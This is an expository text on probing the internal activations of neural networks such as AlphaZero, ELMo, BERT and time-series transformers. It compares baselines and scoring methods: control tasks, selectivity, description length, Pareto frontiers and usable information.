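McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) included both the base rate and the raw input among their comparisons in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. Its network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 16,384 activations. The researchers recorded these activations for positions from 100,000 human games and fitted linear observers for a wide range of chess concepts. Some of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers programmed another 116 themselves.

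For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing was right half the time. They then rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and a perfect observer scored 1. An accuracy of $a$ becomes $(a-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the accuracy of guessing. Allen's test accuracies for material advantage become about 0.04 for the linear observer and 0.21 for the other two. For numeric concepts, McGrath and colleagues used $r^2$, which is 0 for an observer that always predicts the average.

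"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" reports two controls. One fits the same kind of observer to the network's input instead of its activations. The other fits an observer to predict random numbers assigned to the positions, which tests whether it can fit arbitrary labels. The paper also repeats the fits at many points in AlphaZero's training. The positions and the fitting procedure stayed the same, so a change in score between two of these points had to come from the network.

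Stockfish's overall evaluation was hard to predict early in AlphaZero's training, but after 64,000 of the million steps, the observers' $r^2$ exceeded 0.75 by the tenth block. The observers also predicted with high accuracy whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move, and this accuracy rose throughout the network. The researchers learned less about AlphaZero from other concepts. Some scored high at every layer and stage of training, either because their values hardly varied or because an observer could read them from the input. A few, especially ones about pawns, never became readable.

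The input comparison also depends on how the observer is fitted, as piece counts in chess show. AlphaZero's input has separate layers for each side's pieces, and an observer could easily predict either side's piece count from it. But the difference between the two counts became predictable only after training. This seems odd at first, because if one weighted sum gives white's count and another gives black's, subtracting the weights gives the difference.

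McGrath and colleagues attribute the result to the observer's penalty, which favours solutions in which most weights are exactly zero. Under that penalty an observer can use only a small part of the input, but material difference depends on pieces all over the board. Material difference was a linear function of the input from the start. Training did change the network by gathering this information into fewer activations, but saying that AlphaZero "acquired" material difference would be misleading without mentioning the penalty.

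Among the positions where the observer for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off, it rated white's position too highly in 12, and in all 12 white could take black's queen. Stockfish searches further ahead when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation of a position doesn't need to account for the coming capture, but AlphaZero's network has to. The observer apparently predicted something close to Stockfish's evaluation but not identical to it.

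Later work on chess has not always included the input comparison. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Its observers predicted six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and secure knight outposts, in positions labelled by experts. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers and fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. The researchers concluded that early layers represent chess much as humans do and that later layers drift away from human concepts.

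Their main results don't include an observer of the raw board or of an untrained network. The early layers are closest to the board, so they may score highly because an observer can easily recognise these positions from the placement of the pieces. If so, the decline with depth would show only that the network discards details of the board it no longer needs, and we would learn little from it about human concepts.

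Lomasov and colleagues also tested their observers on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. They describe the loss of accuracy as 10–20% and take it as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. In their results, observers trained on ordinary chess lost between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points, and only four of the 18 combinations of concept and observer lost more than ten. Unfamiliar boards could also reduce the accuracy of an observer that reads the raw input, so the loss isn't necessarily evidence about the transformer.

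### What an untrained copy can do

An object model can make a property easier to read without having learned anything about it. In Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network, for example, observers' errors fell along the layers. AlphaZero's network also gives observers more numbers to use before any training, since it turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations per block. An observer of an untrained copy measures how much of a score comes from the network's design alone.

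In *The (Butter)fly Dream*, Niimi (2026) used such a copy to study a simulated fly visual system with 45,669 cells of 65 types. The wiring comes from a map of a real fly's brain, and training had adjusted 734 other parameters so that the network could estimate motion in films. Niimi asked whether the network's activity would reveal that part of a film clip was artificial. Niimi calls the fly network the observer, but in Allen's terms it is the object model, and the observer is a logistic regression on four statistics of each cell type's activity over time.

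Each clip had 19 frames. In the artificial clips, the first five were real and a generative model produced the other 14. Niimi scored the logistic regression by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random artificial clip as more likely to be artificial than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 whatever the share of artificial clips. For comparison, Niimi applied the same method to the untrained fly network and to pixel statistics. Another test used clips with only real frames, but with some neighbouring pairs swapped.

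| Clips to distinguish from real ones | Trained network | Untrained copy | Pixel statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames from a generator that flickers (MDN-RNN) | 0.85–0.96 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Frames from a generator that smooths (RSSM) | 0.96–0.97 | 0.69–0.75 | 1.00 |
| Real frames, one pair swapped | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Real frames, all seven pairs swapped | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

The trained network scores 0.97 on the smoothed clips, but pixel statistics score slightly higher. The swapped frames are stronger evidence that training matters. A swap leaves the set of frames unchanged, so the observer can only detect it from their order. With one swapped pair, the untrained copy and the pixel statistics score barely above chance, while the trained network reaches 0.73.

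The untrained copy has the same wiring as the trained network, so the difference between them must come from training. The comparison doesn't show that the fly's wiring makes the training effective, and Niimi doesn't claim this. The five untrained copies differed only in one starting value per cell type, so they show how well one particular starting point does, and other untrained settings might do better. The pixel statistics are a limited comparison too, since a more powerful observer of the raw frames could presumably detect swapped pairs.

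An observer sometimes scores almost as well on an untrained copy of a network as on the trained one. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (Mavani, Atri and Ji, 2026) examined two data-forecasting models. In one of them, MOMENT, observers identified the type of measurement with a score of 0.50 on the trained model and 0.45 on an untrained copy. They identified the number of variables in a series with a score of 0.26 on both.

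### An audit with several baselines

Mavani and colleagues mainly study Toto, a transformer released by the monitoring company Datadog that forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as the delay in answering requests. They fitted linear observers to its activations for four properties of a series: how often the system takes measurements, the type of measurement, the kind of system it comes from, and how many variables it contains. They repeated the experiment on five random splits of the data, keeping each series within a single part of the split.

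The observers' scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. This removes most of the benefit of always giving the most common answer. An observer that always answered "yes" for Allen's material advantage would get 0.86 for the "yes" class and 0 for the "no" class, for an average of 0.43.

Each observer of Toto had several rivals. Four models received the raw measurements directly, and a simple linear observer received just six summary statistics of the most recent ones. Other linear observers read Toto with random weights, or with its trained blocks in the wrong order. A final observer read the normal Toto but trained on shuffled labels. The table gives the average macro-F1 over the five divisions:

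| Property | Toto | Best model of the raw data | Six statistics | Random weights | Blocks in wrong order | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often measured | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Type of measurement | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Kind of system | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Number of variables | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

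All four of Toto's scores are well above those for shuffled labels, so a study with only that comparison could have reported that Toto represents all four properties. Adding the untrained and reordered versions wouldn't have changed that conclusion much, since Toto beats them too, although only narrowly against the reordered version for the number of variables. But only measurement frequency and type are easier to read from Toto than from the raw series, and the kind of system is equally easy to read from both.

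The number of variables is far easier to read from the raw data than from Toto's activations. Three of the four raw-data models could read it directly from the format of their input, so their advantage is partly unfair. The fourth model and the six-statistics observer could not, but both still beat Toto. Mavani and colleagues suggest that Toto did badly because they averaged its activations over all the variables in a series, which hides how many there were.

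Comparing a linear observer of activations with a nonlinear model of raw data is uneven when the raw-data models have to learn everything from 500 series and Toto has already trained on a large collection. The information about measurement frequency must have been in the series, since no processing could make up for its absence. Toto's lead on this property therefore shows that these raw-data models, with this amount of data, didn't learn to extract the information as well. A larger training set or a better model might reduce the lead.

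Some of Toto's lead might also come from properties that tend to occur together, since some types of measurement are more common in certain kinds of system. The researchers therefore repeated two of the comparisons within narrower groups, such as infrastructure measurements of a single type. Measurement frequency was still easier to read from Toto (0.70) than from the untrained version (0.59) or the six statistics (0.49). These tests had only 11 to 19 series per class and left out the stronger models of the raw data.

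None of these baselines shows whether Toto uses what the observers read, so Mavani and colleagues intervened on another property, the size of the largest spike in the next stretch of data. They blended the activations of series with small upcoming spikes with those of either a series with large spikes or a randomly chosen series. The large-spike series raised the observer's prediction more than the random one did in about 66% of cases. But it made Toto's own forecast spikier than the random one did in only 48%, 43% or 39% of cases, depending on the blend's strength.

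The observer's prediction changed as intended, but the forecast didn't change to match. This is limited evidence, because the observer explained only about 11% of the variation in spike size, no more than the six summary statistics did. It may never have found what Toto uses to forecast spikes. The large-spike and random series could also differ in other ways that affected the forecast. The researchers didn't try the intervention on measurement frequency or type, the two properties for which Toto had beaten every baseline.

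They recommend comparing each score with the strongest baseline for that property and claiming no more than the comparisons support. The result was different for nearly every property they tested, and a general statement that Toto "knows" its data would hide that.

### The network's own output

An observer may also succeed by predicting the object model's output. For example, a player in check must escape it, often by moving the king, so a network trained on human moves should tend to predict king moves in those positions. An observer could then predict check better than chance from the activations that favour a king move, even if nothing in the network represented check separately. To test for this, one could fit another observer to the object model's 64 output probabilities and measure how much accuracy the activations add.

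This comparison matters most when the property is closely related to the output, as in attempts to detect a language model's mistakes. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, fitted linear observers to the middle layers of language models to predict their loss on each token (a word or part of a word). The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. A model that spreads its probability over many tokens will usually have a high loss, so the output alone already gives a good indication of the loss.

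Carmichael used partial correlation to remove this effect. If $s$ is the observer's score, $\ell$ the loss and $c$ the model's lack of confidence in its top choice, the correlation that remains after controlling for $c$ is

$$\rho_{s\ell\cdot c}=\frac{\rho_{s\ell}-\rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the observer's score and the loss each have a correlation of 0.7 with lack of confidence, and nothing else in common. They will then have a correlation of 0.49 with each other, and their partial correlation, controlling for lack of confidence, will be zero.

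In the smallest version of GPT-2, the observer's score had a correlation of 0.51 with the loss. Controlling for confidence and the overall size of the activations reduced it to 0.29, and also controlling for how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens reduced it to 0.21. In a separate test, Carmichael trained a small nonlinear network to predict the loss from the last layer's activations. Controlling for that network's predictions, along with confidence and activation size, left a correlation of 0.14. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and activation size removed an average of 60% of the original correlation, and GPT-2's reduction of 44% was at the bottom of the range. Most of what these observers seemed to detect in the middle layers was therefore already visible in the output, although some correlation remained in most models.

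The correlation that remained after controlling for confidence and activation size was much smaller in some models. In the Pythia family, a set of language models of different sizes trained on the same text, it was about 0.10 in the three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the other six. In one of the three, which has 1.4 billion parameters, it fell from 0.31 early in training to 0.11 by the end, even though the model had become better at predicting text.

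Carmichael concludes that a model's architecture determines whether training preserves this information, but the evidence is thin. Two of the three models have the same architecture and differ only in whether duplicates were removed from their training text. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data can't separate the effect of depth from that of the number of heads. Architecture alone also can't explain the difference between families, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, heads and units per layer, yet their correlations were 0.31 and 0.09.

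## How much of the score the observer supplies itself

A score that beats the usual baselines may still come largely from what the observer learned from its labels. John Hewitt's 2019 post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives an example. You can train a neural network to classify a camera's pictures, but nobody would say that the camera had learned image classification. The pictures contain the information, and the classifier learns how to extract it. If an object model's activations are like those pictures, a high score mainly reflects the observer's ability to extract information.

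Hewitt also describes how this could go unnoticed. Suppose the words of a language fall into three classes, Q, R and S, and a language model's activations separate Q from the other two but don't separate R from S. The activations will usually also reveal which word the model is processing, so an observer can memorise from its labelled examples which words are R and which are S. It will then get all three classes right, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model distinguishes R from S.

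### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much an observer can memorise in this way by giving observers a task that the object model could not have learned. The object model was ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of a layer of word vectors. The text came from the Penn Treebank, in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech labels.

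The control task starts from a list of all the distinct words in the text. Each word gets one of the 45 labels at random, with common labels coming up more often, and keeps it in every sentence. If "run" happens to get the label for prepositions, it counts as a preposition everywhere. The researchers then train the same kind of observer on the same activation vectors, once with the real labels and once with the random ones, and test both on new sentences. Selectivity is the difference:

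$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real property}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

An observer that memorises these labels can reuse them when the same words appear in new sentences, which would not work if the labels were shuffled between individual examples. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also appear in the training text, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

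Hewitt and Liang ran a second pair of tasks on sentence structure. In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to another word, its parent. In "the dog barked", "the" attaches to "dog". The observer has to identify each word's parent. The control version randomly assigns each distinct word to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word, and keeps that assignment in every sentence. The simplest observer for these tasks is bilinear, meaning it takes a weighted sum of products of one word's activations with another's.

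| Task | Observer | Accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Parent in the tree | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

For part of speech, adding hidden layers to the observer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 points on the control task, where the labels are arbitrary. The small gain on the real task could easily come from the observer's greater capacity to memorise. But a linear observer can also memorise, since it gets 71.2% of the arbitrary labels right. For sentence structure, nonlinear observers score three to five points higher than the bilinear observer on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accept that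 a bilinear observer may be unable to extract some information about the syntax trees.

Most of the nonlinear observers' capacity was unnecessary for predicting part of speech. When Hewitt and Liang cut the single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 97.2%, while control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Using fewer training examples or penalising large weights also raised selectivity at some settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain observers, mostly failed to raise it. In observers with two hidden layers, dropout lowered selectivity on part of speech from 4.2 to 3.4. One possible reason is that dropout reduces overfitting, and an observer that memorises each word's label isn't overfitting in the usual sense, since what it memorised also works on new sentences.

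### Two layers that change places

Earlier studies had found that observers predict part of speech slightly better from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang also compared the two layers by selectivity, and included an untrained network that takes ELMo's word vectors as input.

| Activations | Linear accuracy (%) | Linear control accuracy (%) | Linear selectivity | One-hidden-layer accuracy (%) | One-hidden-layer selectivity |
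|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With a linear observer, the first layer leads the second by 0.6 points of accuracy but trails it by 5.4 points of selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the current word is easier to identify from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, so it alone might explain the first layer's higher accuracy. It might also explain why the untrained network matches or slightly beats the second layer when the observer has a hidden layer. Observers of the second layer have less access to word identity and still do about as well, so they must be using something that training added to that layer.

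Selectivity can't show which layer represents part of speech better, and Hewitt writes that the result "merely reopens the question". The second layer is more selective only because its control accuracy is lower, which means that word identity is harder to read there. The reversal also has an exception in Hewitt and Liang's own results. The bilinear observer has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second, although they describe the second layer as more selective for every observer on both tasks.

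### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to penalising observers for memorising at all. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's label from the training text and guesses the most common label for unknown words. A researcher who maximises selectivity therefore favours observers that are bad at looking words up, yet people learn a language partly by memorising words. The control task also removes all ambiguity, because it gives a word like "love" the same label everywhere, even though in real English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb.

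The two sides also disagree about what an observer's mistakes show. Hewitt and Liang found that nonlinear observers, which have a hidden layer, often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while linear observers usually gave the correct singular label. They suspected that the nonlinear observers had detected two signals, "plural" and "proper noun", and combined them into a category that ELMo hadn't formed. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear observers made fewer mistakes overall, so relying on the linear ones would lead to more misreadings.

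Using selectivity also means assuming that success on the control task comes from the observer alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after testing an observer that extracts the property by prompting the language model. The prompted observer scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. It had the lowest selectivity of the observers compared, although another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite ranking. The paper concludes that random labels don't guarantee that the activations contain nothing useful for the control task.

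Hewitt and Liang's results support this objection. The same linear observer gets 75.7%, 71.2% or 65.2% on the control task, depending on which activations it reads. The labels are arbitrary, but the observer has to identify a word before it can look up the label, and some activations make the word easier to identify than others. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the observer and the object model, just as accuracy on the real task does.

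More complex observers are sometimes more selective than simple ones. In *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2022) fitted observers that assign words to six broad categories, such as "biological object" and "cognitive event". On the transformer RoBERTa Large, their most selective nonlinear observer had an accuracy of 57% and a selectivity of 30 points, compared with 40% and 20 points for the most selective linear one. On all 12 models they tested on this task, the nonlinear observers' selectivity was at least as high as the linear observers'.

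### Scoring an observer by description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same observer, sending a label that it gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15. But Bob doesn't start with a trained observer, so the total must include the bits needed to get one to him.

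The online code does this without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree on an untrained observer and a training procedure. Alice sends the first small block of labels with no compression. Both then train the observer on that block, and Alice uses it to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If $K$ is the number of possible labels and the blocks end at examples $t_1,t_2,\dots,t_S$, the total length is

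$$L^{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $x$ stands for the activation vectors, $y$ for the labels, and $\theta_i$ for the observer's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling each time.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. If an observer gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after seeing 100 examples, the code takes about 237 bits: 100 for the first 100 labels and about 137 for the remaining 900. If the observer can only guess until it has seen 500 examples and then does equally well, the code takes about 576 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but the second code is longer because the observer needed more examples to learn the property.

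Alice can instead send the observer's weights explicitly, which Voita and Titov call the variational code. Its length is

$$L^{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\parallel\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the distribution from $\alpha$. Weights that can vary without harming the predictions need little precision, so they take few bits to encode. Voita and Titov's version also removes unneeded units during training.

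They applied both codes to ELMo, with an observer that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table shows the online code lengths, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Code length, real | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second recurrent layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

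On the word vectors, accuracy is higher for the arbitrary labels than for the real ones, but the arbitrary labels need a code nearly twice as long. The variational code shows that some of that length comes from the observer's size. For the first recurrent layer, training reduced the observer's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real labels, and to 272 and 260 for the arbitrary ones. Across ten settings of the observer, accuracy on the word vectors failed to separate the two tasks correctly in eight, while code length always separated them. Changing only the random seed reversed the order of the two recurrent layers by accuracy, but not by code length.

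By code length, part of speech is easier to read from the first recurrent layer than from the second. Selectivity ranks the layers the other way because it subtracts accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real task. If we similarly subtract the real code length from the control code length, we get 419 for the first layer and 602 for the second, so the second layer again ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on whether a researcher gives a layer credit when word identity is hard to read from it.

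Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose recurrent layers had random weights. For part of speech, accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on the copy's, so the error rate almost doubled, from 2.2% to 4.3%. The online code grew from 192,000 bits to 294,000. Voita and Titov take these results as evidence that code length reveals differences that accuracy hides, but the difference in accuracy looks small partly because both scores are near 100%.

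Voita and Titov report that the two codes agree, which is true of most of their results. But for recognising names and for classifying the relation between two expressions, the variational code is shorter on ELMo's first layer than on its second, while the online code is slightly shorter on the second. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code is shorter on the random copy's second layer than on ELMo's. Differences of a few per cent between code lengths are therefore no more reliable than small differences in accuracy. The method is still used, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

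### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Description length combines accuracy and complexity into one number, and the weight it gives each depends on choices such as the agreed distribution $\alpha$. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that one could always choose that distribution to favour a particular observer. They instead train many observers and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. An observer is Pareto optimal if no other is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto-optimal observers form a frontier, and the area under it summarises how good the activations are. This area, measured up to a fixed maximum complexity, is called the hypervolume.

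For linear observers, they measure complexity by the nuclear norm. An observer with several possible labels has a weight matrix $W$ that turns an activation vector into one score per label. Any such matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions, and the amounts of stretching are its singular values $\sigma_i(W)$. The nuclear norm is their sum:

$$\lVert W\rVert_*=\sum_i\sigma_i(W).$$

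It is small if the observer uses few directions, or uses them weakly. When there is only one score, it equals the ordinary length of the weight vector. To get observers of different complexity, the researchers minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid h_i)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_*$$

for many values of $\lambda$, where $h_i$ is the activation vector of example $i$ and $y_i$ its label. A larger $\lambda$ produces a simpler observer. The norm also depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation were ten times larger, weights a tenth of the size would produce the same scores, and the observer would look ten times simpler. Comparisons between object models therefore need activations on a similar scale.

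The nuclear norm doesn't apply to observers with hidden layers, so *Pareto Probing* also measures complexity by memorisation. The researchers shuffle the labels between individual words and record how many of the shuffled labels an observer can fit on its training set. This differs from a control task, which gives all occurrences of a word the same label and tests the observer on new text.

They used these measures to compare BERT, a transformer whose vector for each word depends on the context, with simpler encodings. A "one-hot" encoding carries only the identity of the word, and fastText gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Judged on simplicity alone, the one-hot encoding was the best in all five languages tested. For part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, the one-hot encoding and fastText beat BERT at every level of complexity. The one-hot encoding had an advantage,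 because its vectors changed while the observer trained, which added adjustable numbers that the norm of $W$ doesn't measure.

The researchers attribute the one-hot encoding's advantage over BERT to the ease of part-of-speech tagging. A lookup table of each word's usual part of speech is already right 86% of the time in English, so the result probably doesn't mean that the one-hot encoding represents grammar better. On the harder task of recovering a sentence's whole dependency tree, BERT had a hypervolume of 0.57 in English, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for the one-hot encoding. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but fastText was slightly ahead in Marathi (0.27 against 0.25).

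### What an unrestricted observer measures

All these methods limit the observer or charge it for complexity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues argue that if the aim is to find out how much information the activations contain, researchers should do neither. Let $T$ be the property and $R$ the activations. The information that $R$ carries about $T$ is $I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$, where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains after seeing the activations. Nobody can compute the remaining uncertainty directly, but an observer's average log loss on new data, $H_q(T\mid R)$, can't be lower in expectation. Hence

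$$I(T;R)\ \ge\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R).$$

An observer with a lower loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, an observer that learns the task is no different from one that finds information in the activations, because it can learn to predict the property only from information the activations contain.

This argument has an awkward consequence. By the data processing inequality, activations can't contain more information about a property than the sentence $S$ that produced them. Pimentel and colleagues add the assumption that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations in BERT, which is plausible because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. The sentence is then recoverable from the activations in principle, and

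$$I(T;S)\ \ge\ I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))\ \ge\ I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big)=I(T;S).$$

The first and last quantities are the same, so all of them are equal. BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and the same would be true of an untrained BERT that kept sentences distinct. We would therefore learn about the language from a perfect observer, but nothing about BERT. If a network gives different inputs identical activations, a strong observer could detect the lost information, but it couldn't show that the network had added information.

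Experiments in the same paper show that actual observers are far from perfect. The researchers trained 50 nonlinear observers for each estimate, kept the best, and compared BERT with fastText in 11 languages. In English, part of speech carries 3.61 bits of uncertainty, of which the observer of BERT left 0.23 bits and the observer of fastText left 0.39. In Finnish, however, the observer of BERT left 0.25 bits and the observer of fastText only 0.19. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as fastText's, because they reveal which word is present, and that is enough to look up its fastText vector. The observer evidently couldn't learn this lookup from the available data.

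BERT was ahead on part of speech in only five of the 11 languages. It was ahead in all 11 on labelling the grammatical relation between two words, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that research should focus on how easy a property is to extract. They say they know of almost no attempt to define ease of extraction, and cite a paper on usable information as a possible exception.

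### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the reader can use. For observers, $\mathcal V$ might be all logistic regressions, or all networks with one hidden layer of ten units. The paper motivates this definition with the example of an encrypted message. According to Shannon's theory, the encrypted text contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original, because unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but for a reader who can't decrypt it, it contains practically none.

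With $X$ for the activations and $Y$ for the property, the uncertainty that remains is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the set can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ gives to the correct label after seeing the activations. The uncertainty without the activations, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$, is the lowest loss of a predictor that ignores them. The usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is how much the activations lower that loss, from $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ to $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$.

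If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains linear predictors of a numeric property with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to $r^2$. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "observer-relative". The term fits observers of neural networks because the amount depends on both the activations and the choice of observer, so anyone reporting it has to name the set $\mathcal V$.

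Processing can increase usable information, so it doesn't obey the data processing inequality. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its Shannon information but greatly increases what an ordinary reader can use. A network layer can likewise make information usable to linear observers that couldn't use it before. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding contains much total information but little that a restricted observer can use. It also defines a conditional version, which measures how much usable information the activations add to what the observer already has. When the observer already has the raw input, this is the comparison that many baselines are meant to make.

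Usable information is also easier to estimate than Shannon information. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from $N$ examples. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ for typical sets of predictors and is larger for richer sets. With a very rich set, a researcher may therefore measure overfitting instead of information.

### The exclusive-or in bits

The two-unit property "exactly one unit active", which no straight line could separate, is also called the exclusive-or. It shows how far usable information can depend on the observer. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent units, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $y$ be "yes" if they differ. Half of all inputs are "yes", so the uncertainty about $y$ is 1 bit. The two activations determine $y$, so their Shannon information about it is also 1 bit.

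A logistic regression computes $z=w_aa+w_bb+c$. Its loss in bits is $\log_2(1+e^{-z})$ when the answer is "yes" and $\log_2(1+e^{z})$ when it is "no". In the two "yes" cases, $z$ is $c+(w_a-w_b)$ and $c-(w_a-w_b)$, which average to $c$. In the two "no" cases, it is $c+(w_a+w_b)$ and $c-(w_a+w_b)$, which also average to $c$. Both loss functions curve upwards, so the average of two losses is at least the loss at the average $z$. The average loss over all four cases is therefore at least

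$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+e^{-c})+\tfrac12\log_2(1+e^{c})=\tfrac12\log_2\!\big(2+e^{c}+e^{-c}\big)\ \ge\ 1,$$

because $e^c+e^{-c}$ is never less than 2. The observer reaches the minimum of 1 bit by setting both weights and the constant to zero and giving every input a probability of one half. It does no better than an observer that ignores the activations, so the usable information is zero.

A linear threshold can still get three of the four cases right. An observer that answers "yes" whenever $1-a-b$ is positive is wrong only when both units are $-1$. If we use the same weights in a logistic regression, the loss is about 0.45 bits in each correct case but 4.4 bits in the wrong one, because it assigns the wrong answer a high probability. The average is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing. A linear observer can therefore have an accuracy of 75% on a property even when there is no usable information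 for logistic regression.

The result also depends on how a linear observer turns its weighted sum into a probability. Suppose we keep the threshold and fit one probability to each side of it. On the "yes" side, which contains three of the four cases, the right answer is "yes" two-thirds of the time. On the other side, it is always "no". The average loss is then $\tfrac34\times0.918\approx0.69$ bits, so this observer can use about 0.31 bits. It is as linear as logistic regression in the sense that its output depends on the input only through one weighted sum.

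The earlier nonlinear observer, with its two hidden ReLU units, can use the full bit. Its hidden units add up to $|a-b|$, which is now 2 when $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 when they match. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by a large number gives a large positive score for "yes" and a large negative one for "no", so the loss approaches zero. If the object model's next layer contained the same two units, a logistic regression on that layer could also use the full bit. That layer would add no information, but it would compute the units that the observer otherwise has to compute itself.

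### Which observer to use

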